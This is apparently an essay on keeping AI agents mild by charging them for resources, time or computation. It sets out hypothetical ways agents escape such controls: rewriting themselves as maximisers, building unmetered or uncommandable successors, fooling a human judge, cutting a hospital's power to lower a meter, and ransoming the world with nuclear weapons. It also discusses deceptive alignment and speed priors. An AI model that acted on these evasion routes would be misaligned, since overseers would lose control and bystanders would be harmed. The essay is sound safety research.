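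An incomplete charge can also give an agent with a modest goal a reason to grow resources. The one-car agent, with V and k at 1 and a price of one millionth per unit, used 13.8 units and accepted a one-in-a-million chance of failure, for a total cost of 14.8 millionths. It would therefore buy a self-reproducing machine for anything less than 14.8 units if the machine grew enough free resources to make success practically certain. Without any charge, it would have had no reason to prefer growing resources to buying them. A machine that can colonise galaxies probably costs far more than painting a car, even if the cost is small on an astronomical scale, so this agent might well not buy one, although an agent that wants as many cars as possible would.

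Impatience does not stop expansion either. An agent that cares less about the distant future places almost no value today on a star system that it will reach in a hundred million years. But Bostrom argues that the cost of sending the probe also lies almost a hundred million years ahead, so the agent discounts the cost by nearly the same factor. It will therefore judge in advance that sending the probe is worthwhile if it would judge so when the time comes.

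### The costs a maximiser already counts

Rational maximisers take opportunity costs into account, as Althaus remarked when defending them against the objection that they search for too long. But a maximiser judges these costs by its own goal, as Omohundro's chess robot does, so they give it no reason to leave any resources unused and don't replace an extra charge.

For example, an agent might have two factories, one that makes ten pink cars per kilowatt-hour and another that makes six. A pure maximiser sends power to the better factory first, because the opportunity cost of using a kilowatt-hour in the other is ten cars. Once the better factory is at full capacity, the maximiser sends the remaining power to the other, because that still produces more cars. If the designers charge the agent eight cars' worth of utility per kilowatt-hour, it still runs the better factory but leaves the other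 idle, so the power that factory would have used is available to others.

Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024) applies the same reasoning to sunlight. It responds to the claim that superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone because the solar system has plenty of room. If such a machine surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it would have to leave a gap for Earth to get any sunlight. Earth blocks only about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so the machine would lose as small a share as Bernard Arnault would by giving a stranger $77 of a $170 billion fortune. Yudkowsky expects the machine to refuse, because it would still lose some light and would have no reason to accept that unless it cared about something the gap would help.

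If the machine is charged for each unit of sunlight, it would save something by leaving the gap that lets light reach Earth. But the charge is the same in every direction, so for a machine with a linear goal, Earth's sunlight is worth collecting whenever the rest is. A machine that stops at some amount may still take Earth's share before it stops. Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar argument about an AI that is content with a few solar systems, since it would start work on Earth, where the easiest materials to use would be.

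Opportunity cost is also weakest once the task is done, which is when people most want the agent to stop. While the car is still grey, the agent can't use the same energy for both checking the colour and painting. Once the car is pink, an agent with no other goal gives up almost nothing it values by checking again. A charge that the agent wants to avoid for its own sake is the same before and after the car is painted.

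### A price or a cap?

Designers could instead limit an agent's resources and let it do what it likes within the limit. Economists have compared charges and limits for decades, mainly as ways to control pollution. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), asked whether the managers of a large organisation should control an activity directly or set a price and rely on people to maximise their own profit or utility. Pizer, in *Prices vs. Quantities Revisited*, explains that a tax fixes the cost of the last unit of compliance but leaves the amount of compliance uncertain, while a quota fixes the amount and leaves the cost uncertain.

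A penalty of λ per unit guarantees that the agent spends no unit on something worth less than λ to it, but doesn't limit how many units it uses. A cap does, though it may stop the agent just before it finishes something valuable. The difference matters when resources take less energy to produce. Suppose a unit of steel takes one kilowatt-hour to make, and a new process reduces this to a thousandth of a kilowatt-hour. The agent with one car to paint behaves as before. For the agent that wants as many as possible, suppose each unit of steel is worth 0.9 millionths.

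| Restraint | Steel used to make one car pink, before → after | Steel used to make as many pink cars as possible, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one millionth per kilowatt-hour | 13.8 → 20.7 units | None → everything |
| Cap of 10 units of steel | 10 → 10 units | 10 → 10 units |
| Cap of 10 kilowatt-hours | 10 → 10,000 units | 10 → 10,000 units |

The cap on steel holds in both cases, while the price fails badly for the unlimited goal. But a cap on energy lets steel use grow a thousandfold, so the designers have to cap the resource they care about. People often do more of something when it takes fewer resources, a tendency environmental economists call *rebound*. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, propose replacing optimisation with satisficing and capping resources to limit rebound in the economy that develops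 AI. Their caps would apply to a whole economy rather than one machine's objective, but the reason for preferring a cap applies to both.

A cap, unlike a price, gives an agent no reason to use less than its limit. If the cap is ten units, the agent will use all ten, even if two would have been plenty and the other eight only make it slightly more certain of reaching its goal. Designers can use both, with a price to discourage waste and a cap in case the price is too low.

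Weitzman found that the choice between prices and quantity limits depends on how steeply the costs and benefits change. Prices do better when the harm from each extra unit is roughly constant, because getting the amount somewhat wrong isn't a disaster, while quantity limits do better when the harm rises sharply beyond some point. If people mainly fear that an AI will use so much that it takes over what everyone else depends on, the harm rises sharply, which favours a limit. Neither method works if it applies only to purchases, because the agent can get around both with the machine that doubles every month.

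A more capable agent also gets more done within the same limit, such as ten units of steel. *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another page by Yudkowsky and Soares, makes this observation about people as they become smarter and better resourced. The same is true whether effort is capped or priced.

### Setting λ in advance

To choose a price, designers have to know how useful resources will be to the agent in future. If V and k are both 1, the price that makes the one-car agent stop at five units is e^(−5), or about 0.0067. If resources turn out to be twice as effective, so that k is 2, the agent stops at 2.8 units at that price. If they are half as effective, it stops at 8.6. These errors are tolerable, but for a linear goal at constant cost, the same error of a factor of two can decide whether the agent does nothing or takes everything. A price high enough to hold back such an agent after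 every future improvement in its technology would keep it from doing any work today.

Designers could try to find the price by experiment, starting high and reducing it until the agent does something useful. Armstrong and Levinstein consider this method for their impact penalty and think it unsafe. Designers might lower the penalty's weight a million times and see no change, and then the next reduction could take the agent straight past useful work into dangerous behaviour. They add that there may be no safe setting, because if people would notice and react to anything the agent did, every useful action might have a large impact. A charge for resources avoids this second problem, because painting a car uses about the same amount of paint however many people talk about it. A sudden jump is still possible, as the linear case and the choice between hand-painting and the factory both show.

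Finding the right penalty by trial and error is slow even when mistakes are harmless. Ramirez and colleagues describe training a neural network in which at least half of the connections had to be zero. With a penalty for non-zero connections, it took seven complete training runs to find a weight that gave about the right result. They explain that such a weight has no meaning by itself because it only sets an exchange rate between quantities in different units, and that a value that works for one task may fail on another. If there are several requirements, the weights also have to suit each other. Designers who wanted to charge an agent for energy, money, raw materials and time would face all of these problems. If they instead capped its energy use at ten kilowatt-hours, they would at least know how much they were allowing.

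Ramirez and colleagues prefer methods that specify the limit directly. One of these uses a penalty, but raises its weight when the network exceeds the limit and lowers it when the network is below the limit. With suitable damping, this method finds the right answer in the example where no fixed weight does. It works because a training run can exceed the limit for a while without hurting anyone. An agent acting in the world might do irreversible damage before the penalty had risen enough to stop it.

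Designers could avoid some of these difficulties by giving the agent a goal with diminishing returns from the start. *Risk-Averse AIs*, a 2026 report from the research organisation Forethought, recommends something close to this. If the goal also has an upper bound, the limit of V/λ on the agent's expected use applies, but the price must still be low enough for the agent to take on the hardest job that people want done. An agent will only take on a job that needs a thousand units if success is worth more than a thousand times λ. V/λ is then more than a thousand, so the limit doesn't rule out spending a thousand units on a job that needs five.

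Companies would also face commercial pressure to keep λ low. Yudkowsky and Soares expect companies to avoid training AI to give up on problems that take too much effort, because persistent agents are more profitable. Lowering λ from one millionth to one billionth could look like routine tuning, whereas removing a published cap would be a visible change. This is one of the objections Ramirez and colleagues raise against fixed penalties in general.

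## Can charging an agent for its time or its thinking keep it mild?

Designers who charge for steel or energy have to guess how useful each unit will be to a machine they haven't built yet. Time is easier to price, because they usually know roughly how long a job should take. In 2019 the AI-safety researcher Linda Linsefors proposed an agent that maximises

U(T) − λT

Here T is the time at which the agent finishes, measured from when it starts optimising. The agent chooses T along with its plan. U(T) depends only on the state of the world at time T, and λ is the charge per unit of time, such as a day. U must also have a highest and a lowest possible value, Umax and Umin.

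The limit of V/λ on an agent's expected resource use has a counterpart here. Stopping immediately scores at least Umin, and a plan that finishes at T scores at most Umax − λT, so the longest run is

(Umax − Umin)/λ

If U is 1 when at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, a charge of λ = 0.01 per day limits the agent to 100 days. Designers can choose λ based on the longest run they would tolerate. Most runs would be much shorter. For example, if each day of work or checking removes about 63% of the remaining chance of failure, the agent stops after 4.6 days.

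Linsefors's claim that the agent will never go on for longer than the limit is true if the agent commits to a finishing time at the start. But Linsefors also allows T to be one of the agent's actions, and if the agent can decide as it goes along, the limit applies only to its average working time. Suppose each day of work has a 2% chance of success. Another day then always adds 0.02 in expected value and brings a charge of 0.01, so the agent carries on until it succeeds, however long it has already worked. It takes 50 days on average, but there is about a 13% chance that it will still be working after day 100. An agent that had to name its finishing time in advance would choose 35 days and would fail about half the time.

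### Why time, and why not a deadline?

Other researchers had tried to charge agents for their impact on the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein did. Linsefors thought this very hard to get right. If the measure of impact depends on the AI's understanding of human values, it adds no safety, because it fails whenever that understanding fails. If it ignores human values, it has to cope with a world that can change in too many ways. Time is a single number, and measuring it takes no view about what people value. (One reader doubted the argument, asking why a method such as attainable utility preservation, which charges an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals, would need to know human values.)

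She preferred physical time to a count of computing operations because it covers both thinking and acting, and because the clock keeps running when the agent hands work to something else. She called this an intuition. She also worried that relativity leaves "the state of the world at time T" undefined, but readers thought choosing one frame of reference, such as the AI's own position and speed at the start, would easily fix this.

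A fixed deadline would be simpler, but designers don't know in advance when further work will stop being worthwhile. A deadline also only sets a maximum, so an agent that finishes early has no reason to stop. Charging the agent gives it a reason, and still lets the designers limit the whole run.

Linsefors hoped that this would make mistakes in the goal less dangerous. She argued that the goal has to be exactly right if nothing limits how hard an agent optimises, but only almost exactly right if something does. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formalises the idea. In its model, a capable enough agent that maximises a proxy causes a catastrophe unless the designers supply an astronomical amount of information about what they want. With only a modest amount, an agent with sufficiently restricted capabilities can still improve on the status quo. The paper calls this Goldilocks'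 law. The result supports restraint in general, but charging an agent for time restrains it only if it can't do much harm quickly.

### After the agent finishes

Nothing that happens after T affects the score, so the formula doesn't determine what the agent will do next. Linsefors didn't want a powerful optimiser left running with no goal, since it might pursue some tiny accidental incentive for ever. Uncertainty about the time makes this worse. An agent that is 99.9% sure that T has passed still cares about the 0.1% chance that it hasn't, because its actions can affect its score only in that case. It therefore behaves as if its clock were wrong, and its behaviour becomes stranger as a wrong clock becomes less likely.

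Her remedy was to reward the agent for being off:

U(T) − λT + P(the AI is off at time T)

She knew of no good objective definition of "off", so she counted the AI as off if a person at the start, shown the world as it will be at T, would agree that the AI and all its sub-agents and successors are off. Since this definition relies on human judgement anyway, she suggested also asking whether the world is OK, meaning not significantly worse or in greater danger than at the start.

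Rewarding an AI for being off has its own risks. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) considers making shutdown an AI's main goal, with useful work as a secondary goal or as a condition of being allowed to shut down. Such an AI might blow up the world to make sure it was off. It might also launch other AIs to check that it had succeeded, or delay shutting down while it arranged the world to favour its plan. Linsefors's formula gives the agent some reason to avoid each of these, because the judge would object to the explosion and to any successors still running, and the agent loses λ for every day of preparation.

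But her agent adds the reward for shutdown to its other goals, so it will trade one against the other. It will accept a plan that raises U by 0.3 even if the plan leaves a 20% chance that the agent is still running. The shutdown reward is also worth up to 1, so with a charge of 0.01 per day, the longest possible run rises from 100 days to 200. An agent unsure whether it had left a copy of itself somewhere could spend the extra time looking.

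The opposite worry is that the agent will switch itself off and do nothing else. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an agent that seeks immediate shutdown as fairly safe but not very useful. Linsefors's agent avoids this if the job is worth more than the time it takes, because it can do the job first and still collect the reward for being off.

### An agent in a hurry

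A reader of Linsefors's proposal doubted that an AI working as fast as possible could be safe in any meaningful sense. Suppose U is 1 if a certain widget exists and 0 otherwise, and ordering the parts normally takes a few weeks. The AI could get the widget sooner by seizing nuclear weapons and holding the world to ransom to make everyone at the widget factory work without a break until they die. Or it could build self-replicating machines that make the widget quickly, even if they are toxic or nobody can turn them off.

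Without the judge, a violent plan that is quicker and equally certain to work wins at any charge above zero. With the judge, whether it wins depends on whether the AI expects to be found out. Suppose an ordinary order takes 21 days, the ransom takes two, and the AI can switch itself off after either. Doing nothing scores 1 at any charge, because the AI is off and the world is OK.

| Price of a day | Score for an ordinary order | Score for the ransom if the judge would certainly object | Chance of fooling the judge above which the ransom is best |
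|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.79 | 0.98 | 81% |
| 0.04 | 1.16 | 0.92 | 24% |
| 0.06 | 0.74 | 0.88 | 12% |

If the judge would certainly object, the ransom always scores less than doing nothing. But as the daily charge rises, the honest plan scores lower, so a smaller chance of fooling the judge is enough for the ransom to beat it. At 0.06 per day, the AI won't order the widget and chooses only between doing nothing and the ransom. The same reader remarked that a large enough λ makes the AI "safe and useless", but in this example the AI becomes useless at a lower λ than the one that makes it safe.

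Linsefors partly answers the objection about haste. To guard against this kind of harm, she recommends testing whether the world is OK, and she concedes that the time penalty does little about side effects that nobody has tried to specify. The reader replied that preventing the harm then depends entirely on the judge. A judge looking only at time T could also miss harm that comes later. For instance, the AI might alter physics data so that people later destroy themselves with an experiment they believe is safe. Her definition of OK rules out leaving the world in greater danger, but the judge would have to notice that the data were wrong. Another reader thought time pressure might help, since the AI might find honesty quicker than working out how to fool anyone.

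Current language-model agents face a milder form of the problem. *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) lists strict time limits and step budgets among the pressures on them. If an agent has too few steps left to complete the required checks, it must either fail the task or skip the checks. Charging for time doesn't force that choice, but it does penalise every check the agent runs.

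A charge for time also gives the agent a reason to acquire other resources. Suppose a job takes 100 days of work by one machine, and the agent needs 0.01 days, about a quarter of an hour, to get control of each machine it uses. If it first collects n machines and then divides the work among them, it takes

0.01n + 100/n

days. The quickest choice is 100 machines, which finish the job in two days. If the agent becomes a hundred times faster at taking control of machines, it collects 1,000 of them and finishes in about five hours. It pays nothing for the machines themselves, so the limit on its time does not limit how many it takes.

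One reader also asked how designers could set λ safely, and Linsefors offered no procedure beyond the formula for the longest run. Another pointed out that the agent still searches all plans and finishing times for the best combination, which is not mild at all. Linsefors has a partial answer, because her clock starts when the optimisation starts and so charges the agent for a long search. But it wasn't clear how much control such an agent would have over its own searching.

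### Charging for thought

Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* starts from that difficulty. In the usual mathematical picture, an agent stands outside the world and works out the expected utility of each action before acting. Its calculations are not part of any outcome, so a utility function over outcomes can't penalise them. A real agent is *embedded*, meaning that it thinks inside the world it acts on, for example on a chip that draws power and gives off heat. Its utility function can therefore score outcomes lower if the chip has done a lot of work.

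An agent charged for its time or thinking can follow the stopping rule and still be an ordinary maximiser. Kinniment compares this with animals, which would always benefit from being cleverer if thinking used no resources. People even trade mental effort against physical pain when an experiment makes them choose.

Kinniment usually imagines a charge on computation. A broader charge, such as one on energy, would also cover thinking to some extent. Embedded agents face an opportunity cost of thinking even without a charge, but it may be very small.

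Like the agent with the increasingly hard puzzles, an embedded agent may do best to switch itself off once further computation isn't worth the charge, even with no separate reward for being off. An agent charged for computation is charged for as long as it thinks, whereas Linsefors's agent is charged only until T. It therefore still has a reason to stay inactive after it has finished, provided the charge covers everything it computes.

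Charging an agent for its thinking doesn't make it hurry the way charging it for time does. An agent charged only for computation can wait three weeks for the parts, as long as it doesn't think much in the meantime. But it may still take over the paint factory if that plan is easy to find.

Designers would probably find it hard to charge an agent for choosing a plan without also charging it for carrying the plan out. Both use the same chip, and an agent often decides what to do next while it is doing something else. Kinniment expects a real charge to apply to computation in general, and therefore to affect which plan the agent prefers as well as how hard it searches for one.

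Suppose the designers want the agent to accept the first plan worth at least 0.8. In the earlier example, this required a cost of 0.02 for each plan examined. If examining a plan takes two units of computation, the designers must charge 0.01 per unit. Now suppose the agent can paint a car in two ways. A careful method is worth 0.9 and takes 30 units of computation, because the agent keeps checking that there is no paint on the windows and nobody in the car. A crude method is worth 0.7 and takes five units.

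| Charge per unit of computation | Careful method | Crude method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 0.87 | 0.695 |
| 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.65 |

The charge that produces the right amount of searching also makes the agent prefer the crude method. Designers could reduce this problem, as Kinniment suggests, by building systems in which every plan takes little computation to carry out, or about the same amount. But simple plans would still have an advantage because they are easier to think about. Simple plans aren't necessarily bad, but designers couldn't adjust the agent's mildness separately from its preference for them. If only a high charge makes the agent mild enough, the agent may no longer do its job well.

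Kinniment is fairly confident that an embedded agent with a stake in its own thinking would behave differently from one without, but very unsure whether anyone could use this to control how hard the agent optimises. Nobody knows how to define "thinking" so that it covers the agent's delegates and successors but not everything that people will ever think. Real agents also have to decide what to think about while knowing little about what they will learn, so charging them for thinking might have more complicated and less safe effects than making them settle for good enough. She leaves open how large the charge should be and how much ability the agent would lose.

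### Charging during training

Kinniment also left open how to count the computation used in training. A trained network can learn habits that took enormous amounts of computation to find, then follow them using almost none. Some researchers have proposed penalising computation during training itself, but their aim is to influence which program the training produces. That program need not try to limit its own computation afterwards.

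A *speed prior* is a training process that favours programs that compute less. It might help avoid *deceptive alignment*, in which an AI has a goal that it knows its developers don't want, and behaves well in training so that it can pursue this goal later. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes this as the risk of greatest concern. Tests of behaviour may not reveal it, because the AI behaves well on purpose. But a deceptive program has to compute more than an honest one, because it must work out that good behaviour serves its plans and keep checking whether the time has come to stop behaving well. A speed prior should therefore favour honest programs.

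Paul Colognese's 2022 post *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* argues that the penalty should apply to average computation, not the maximum. Suppose half the training tasks are easy and half are hard, and an honest program uses 2 units of computation on an easy task and 10 on a hard one. A deceptive program also uses 10 on a hard task, but it uses 3 on an easy one because it needs an extra unit to scheme. Both programs have a maximum of 10, but the honest one averages 6 and the deceptive one 6.5, so only a penalty on the average favours the honest program.

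An ordinary neural network does the same amount of computation each time it runs, whatever the input. Developers can vary this by letting it answer from an early layer, or by running it several times on a hard question and penalising extra runs. They also have commercial reasons to do so. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* adds a small penalty for each piece of text that a model writes while reasoning. Colognese warns that an already deceptive program might do badly in its early layers to get more time to think. One with a memory could work out its plans once and store them, which would make the penalty less effective. Too strong a penalty could also produce a program that only looks up memorised answers and fails on anything new.

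Deceptive programs may need only slightly more computation than honest ones. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that takes fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If deciding to play along takes at least ten steps, it uses about 0.1% of the available computation. Training also tends to favour simplicity, and a deceptive program might have a simpler goal, but he estimates that this would save no more than 0.0001% of the network's parameters. On this rough estimate, the extra computation outweighs the saving, so training would favour the honest program. Carlsmith adds that other choices could outweigh either effect, such as when developers stop training or how much room they give the model for written reasoning. Developers could put scheming at a greater disadvantage by putting models under more time pressure, but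 some ways of doing this come close to using less capable models.

The main objection is that penalising running time can favour a program that searches quickly for other programs, and the programs it finds need not be fast. The AI-safety researcher Evan Hubinger makes this objection in a 2019 post, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*. Suppose developers train one program to do many tasks, each of which begins with new examples, such as pictures to sort into categories it hasn't seen before. The fastest program for the whole set might do some machine learning of its own. For each task it would quickly search for a smaller program that fits the examples, and then run it. Because the penalty favours a quick search, the result would be whichever smaller program is easiest to find. This could be a simple program that has a goal nobody wanted and isn't necessarily fast.

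One reader asked why the fastest program would search at all, since a penalty that removes unnecessary computation should also remove the search and leave only the answers. Hubinger replied that a table of answers gets bigger with every new task, and that for some problems a general method seems hard to beat. For example, walking downhill is probably a quicker way to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped curve than looking the curve up. Another reader noticed that Hubinger's formal proof never uses the definition of deception. The proof shows that if the fastest program for a varied set of tasks is deceptive on one of them, there is also a single task whose fastest program is deceptive. It doesn't show that such a set exists, and his argument about machine learning only makes that plausible.

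Hubinger concludes that a penalty on computation can't be the whole solution but might be part of one. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 post, goes further and argues that a well-tuned penalty could largely prevent deception that arises because training favours simple goals. It sets aside the case in which a program acquires a bad goal early in training and protects that goal from change once it understands its situation.

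## Can the agent escape the charge by delegating, rebuilding itself or fooling the meter?

Hubinger objected that training might produce a program that does its work through other programs, which the penalty does little to restrain. An agent that understands how it is charged for resources could deliberately hand the job to a machine that isn't charged, or tamper with whatever measures its use. This worry first came up about satisficers.

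In *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, Armstrong argues that an agent with a threshold on its expected utility has an easy way to reach it, which is to rewrite itself as a maximiser. A maximiser of U always takes the decision with the highest expected U, and a satisficer sometimes takes a lower one. So the expected value of U is at least as high with a maximiser at work as with an otherwise identical satisficer:

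E(U | an agent maximises U) ≥ E(U | an agent satisfices U)

Armstrong allows an exception for worlds where others punish the agent for being a maximiser. If the satisficer's own strategy is complicated and rewriting itself as a maximiser is simple, rewriting is easier. He concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers find a way to forbid every form of this rewriting.

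The inequality alone doesn't give the agent a reason to change. One reader objected that a satisficer that already expects nine paperclips has all it wants. Armstrong answered that an agent might be unable to reach its target without changing, and a reader called BruceyB gave an example.

Sally the Satisficer has a target of nine expected paperclips and goes on a game show, which starts with a coin toss. If she loses the toss, she gets eight clips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows that she will accept the nine, because nine meets her target. Before the toss, then, she expects

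½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

which is below her target. A maximiser would hold out for the ten and could expect

½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9

Becoming a maximiser meets the target and remaining a satisficer doesn't, so Sally rewrites herself.

She wouldn't need to if she could choose a complete strategy before the toss and stick to it, which decision theorists call being *updateless*. She would plan to refuse the nine clips. Armstrong didn't find this reassuring, because such a satisficer already behaves like a maximiser. It might also rewrite itself as a precaution if it doubted that it could work out every move in advance. Another reader thought the resemblance was only partial, because when several strategies clear the threshold, the updateless satisficer still uses whatever rule it has for choosing among them.

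A reader raised a more basic objection, that the result depends on where Armstrong put the threshold. Sally's utility function counts every clip, and the rule that nine are enough is not part of it, so the rule only gets in the way of her goal. The reader compared this to describing an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys a law that he can suspend at will. If Sally's utility were instead capped at nine clips, her expected utility would be 8.5 whichever prize she would take, and she would gain nothing by rewriting herself. Armstrong replied that a capped agent is already a maximiser, and the two agreed that the rest of their dispute was about words.

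The original Sally lacks *reflective stability*. According to Arbital's *Reflective stability*, an agent is stable in some respect if, when it can choose how to build a successor or change its own code, it will only build successors that think similarly in that respect. A satisficer is reflectively *consistent*, because it approves of building another satisficer, but not stable, since it may also approve of building a maximiser. Stability doesn't guarantee safety, since a paperclip maximiser is stable in caring only about paperclips.

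A satisficer can also do harm without changing its own code. One of Armstrong's readers pointed out that building a machine to gather resources is often a simple way to reach a target, and that the machine may keep running unsupervised after the satisficer has reached it. Another mentioned a paperclip machine that copies itself, which is far from being a maximiser but still extremely dangerous. Armstrong had tried requiring the agent to keep its expected utility above the target permanently, but concluded that it would then blind itself or switch itself off on reaching the target, so that no new information could lower its expected utility.

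### Would the agent keep its own charge?

A cost-sensitive maximiser looks better placed than Sally because λC is part of its objective. Kinniment suggests that it might be reflectively stable by default. An agent that stops searching because stopping best serves its objective has no reason to become a different kind of agent.

A theorem in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) supports the general idea. Everitt and colleagues describe a chess-playing agent that finds a bug in its text interface, which lets it type a command instead of a move and replace its utility function with one that always returns the highest score. If the agent judges each future moment by whatever utility function it will have then, it types the command. If it doesn't foresee that changing its code will change its later behaviour, it is indifferent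 to the change and may damage itself by accident. If it foresees the consequences and judges them by its present goal, it leaves the function alone, because its future self would stop trying to win at chess. Everitt and colleagues prove that every later version of this third kind of agent will act optimally by the original goal.

A cost-sensitive maximiser could issue a command that sets λ to zero, but the agent that is charged 0.02 for each plan it examines and expects a net score of 0.8 would keep its charge. With λ at zero, its future self might examine 99 plans and find one worth 0.99 on average. By the agent's present standards, the charge for examining those plans would be 1.98, giving a net score of −0.99.

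The proof doesn't quite cover this agent. It assumes that utility depends only on what the agent does in the world and what it observes, not on which program it runs. Under that assumption, two chess programs that make the same moves get the same score, but a charge for computation gives the faster one a higher score. The argument about setting λ to zero doesn't need that assumption. A more serious gap is that the agent preserves its goal, which may not cover what other machines compute.

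One of Kinniment's readers argued that an agent might want to think efficiently itself without wanting the same of any agents it builds. If it could build a copy of itself without the charge, the reader saw no obvious reason why it wouldn't.

Suppose C counts only the plans that the agent examines itself. The agent expects 0.8 from searching. A successor that searches for free can expect 0.99 after 99 plans and get as close to 1 as anyone likes after more, and none of its search adds to its maker's C. The agent therefore does better to build the successor whenever that costs less than 0.2. It could gain even from building an exact copy of itself, which would be charged for its own search. The copy would stop at the first plan worth at least 0.8, which is worth 0.9 on average, so its maker gains up to 0.1 by passing the job on. The copy has the same reason to pass it on again.

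The agent saves more by escaping the charge when the price is higher. At a price of c per plan, searching is worth 1 − √(2c), so a searcher that isn't charged is worth up to √(2c) more. But the agent may also be charged for working out how to build the successor. The last two columns below assume that this takes as much thought as examining five plans.

| Price per plan | Score if the agent searches | Gain from a free searcher | Cost of designing it | Does the agent build it? |
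|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.001 | Yes |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | Yes |
| 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Indifferent |
| 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | No |

So a high enough charge can deter the agent from building a successor, but only if building one takes a lot of the thinking it is charged for. If the design takes only two plans' worth of thought, the agent builds the successor at any charge below 0.5, and at 0.5 it has no reason to build one or to search for plans itself. If it can buy or copy a successor with hardly any thought, raising the charge only makes the successor more attractive. This last case seems the most likely, because copying software is usually easy.

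The gain disappears if the successor's searching counts towards its maker's C. The maker is then charged 0.02 for every plan that either of them examines, and can expect at most 0.8 minus the charge for building the successor. If it builds one anyway, perhaps because the successor can work somewhere the maker can't, it does best if the successor also stops at 0.8. The maker could ensure this with a fixed rule, so the successor doesn't need a charge of its own. The maker therefore passes on its restraint, as reflective stability requires.

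### Which charges follow a successor?

Linsefors's charge for time still applies if the agent delegates to a successor, because the clock keeps running and anything achieved after the clock stops adds nothing to U(T). If the charge covered only the time during which *the agent* runs, and the goal counted pink cars whenever they appeared, the agent could spend an hour building a successor and then switch itself off.

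But a charge for time doesn't depend on how many machines are working, which is why the agent in a hurry gathered 100 of them. Developers who run teams of AI agents have met this problem in practice. *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for systems in which a main agent hands tasks to sub-agents, measures efficiency in "critical steps". When several sub-agents work at once, only the slowest one's steps count, so a hundred sub-agents taking ten steps each add ten critical steps, the same as one sub-agent would. The benchmark separately reports the bill, which includes every *token* (a small piece of text) that the models read or write. An agent would have a reason to use as many helpers as it could find if it were charged for critical steps instead of the bill.

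Designers of these systems can usually include delegated work in the charge. *AOrchestra* (2026) gives its main agent the objective U − λC, where U is 1 for success and the cost C can include tokens, tool calls, delay or money. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) distinguishes the tokens a program exchanges with an agent it consults from those the agent uses internally before answering. If the program were charged only for the first kind, it could send a one-line question and get a one-line reply without being charged for a million tokens of internal work. *COLLATOR* (2026) avoids this by making its main agent's reward depend on the tokens its workers use, weighted by each worker's capacity.

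These meters work because every worker runs through an account that the developers can read. The meters wouldn't record resources used by a successor running on a stranger's computer.

Designers could charge for a broader resource. One of Kinniment's readers proposed *negentropy*, roughly the usable order that physical processes consume, and thought this would make the system "genuinely bounded". No machine can work for long without consuming some. But Armstrong's 2016 post *Tackling the subagent problem preliminary analysis* lists a limit on negentropy among the restrictions that an AI can evade by creating another agent. Changing the unit doesn't help if the limit covers only the AI's own use.

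The designers could charge the agent for everyone's resource use, but it could then reduce the charge by cutting other people's use. Suppose the agent works in a town that would use 1,000 kilowatt-hours a day without it, and the designers charge it for any use above 1,000. The meter would count the electricity used by a hidden successor within the town limits. But the agent could use 200 kilowatt-hours, cut other people's use by 200, and incur no charge. If the designers instead charge it for all the electricity the town uses, it can raise its score by cutting off the hospital's power.

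### What counts as a successor?

Designers could avoid charging the agent for the hospital's electricity if they could say which machines are acting for it. Armstrong has worked on this problem for years without finding a good definition. In *The subagent problem is really hard*, a 2015 post, he observes that an AI told to achieve a goal within a limited number of computer cycles can use those cycles to create a *subagent*, another agent that works towards the same goal without the limit. An AI with a limit on energy could do the same.

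He then asks what would count as a subagent. It might be a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate. A pile of rocks with water running through it could be conceptual art or a slow computer. His best idea was to look for things that react intelligently to events. For example, if a meteor were heading for Earth, a capable subagent would divert it. But an AI with a reason to hide its subagents could program them not to react in whatever way the definition specified. According to the 2016 post, an imperfect definition gives the AI a reason to build something that falls just outside it.

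That post also tries to measure how much thinking the AI has delegated. A paperclip sits behind one of a hundred doors, and opening any door seals the rest. The AI is about to be put to sleep, and shortly afterwards a voice will announce where the clip is. Before then, the AI can arrange for a small robot to open a door. The robot has a 1% chance of finding the clip if it picks a door at random, but is certain to find it if it listens to the announcement. The difference gives some idea of how much information the robot processes on the AI's behalf.

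If a guard stands in front of the doors, a robot with a neutron bomb can kill the guard without looking, a robot with a cannon has to aim, and an unarmed robot has to talk its way past. The most violent robot needs to think the least, so even a charge that tracked delegated thinking perfectly would favour the bomb, unless something else in the agent's score penalised using it. Armstrong expected his measure to fail without some further idea.

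His later work on impact penalties shows what can happen when designers avoid the definition and measure only the original agent. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020) describes a robot on a grid that wants to reach a blue button. The designers penalise the robot for becoming better able to reach a red button than it was at the start. The short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the robot ought to take a long detour. Instead it builds a second robot from nearby parts and sends that down the short corridor. This avoids the penalty, which depends on how quickly the *first* robot could reach the red button, because the first robot hasn't moved.

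This works only if the first robot can't steer the second. If the second would obey a shout of "go south", the first could get the red button pressed quickly, and the penalty would rise. The first robot therefore has to give up control of the second to avoid the penalty. Designers who charged an agent for the energy used by everything under its control would create a similar incentive, because the agent would do best to build successors that nobody, including itself, could command.

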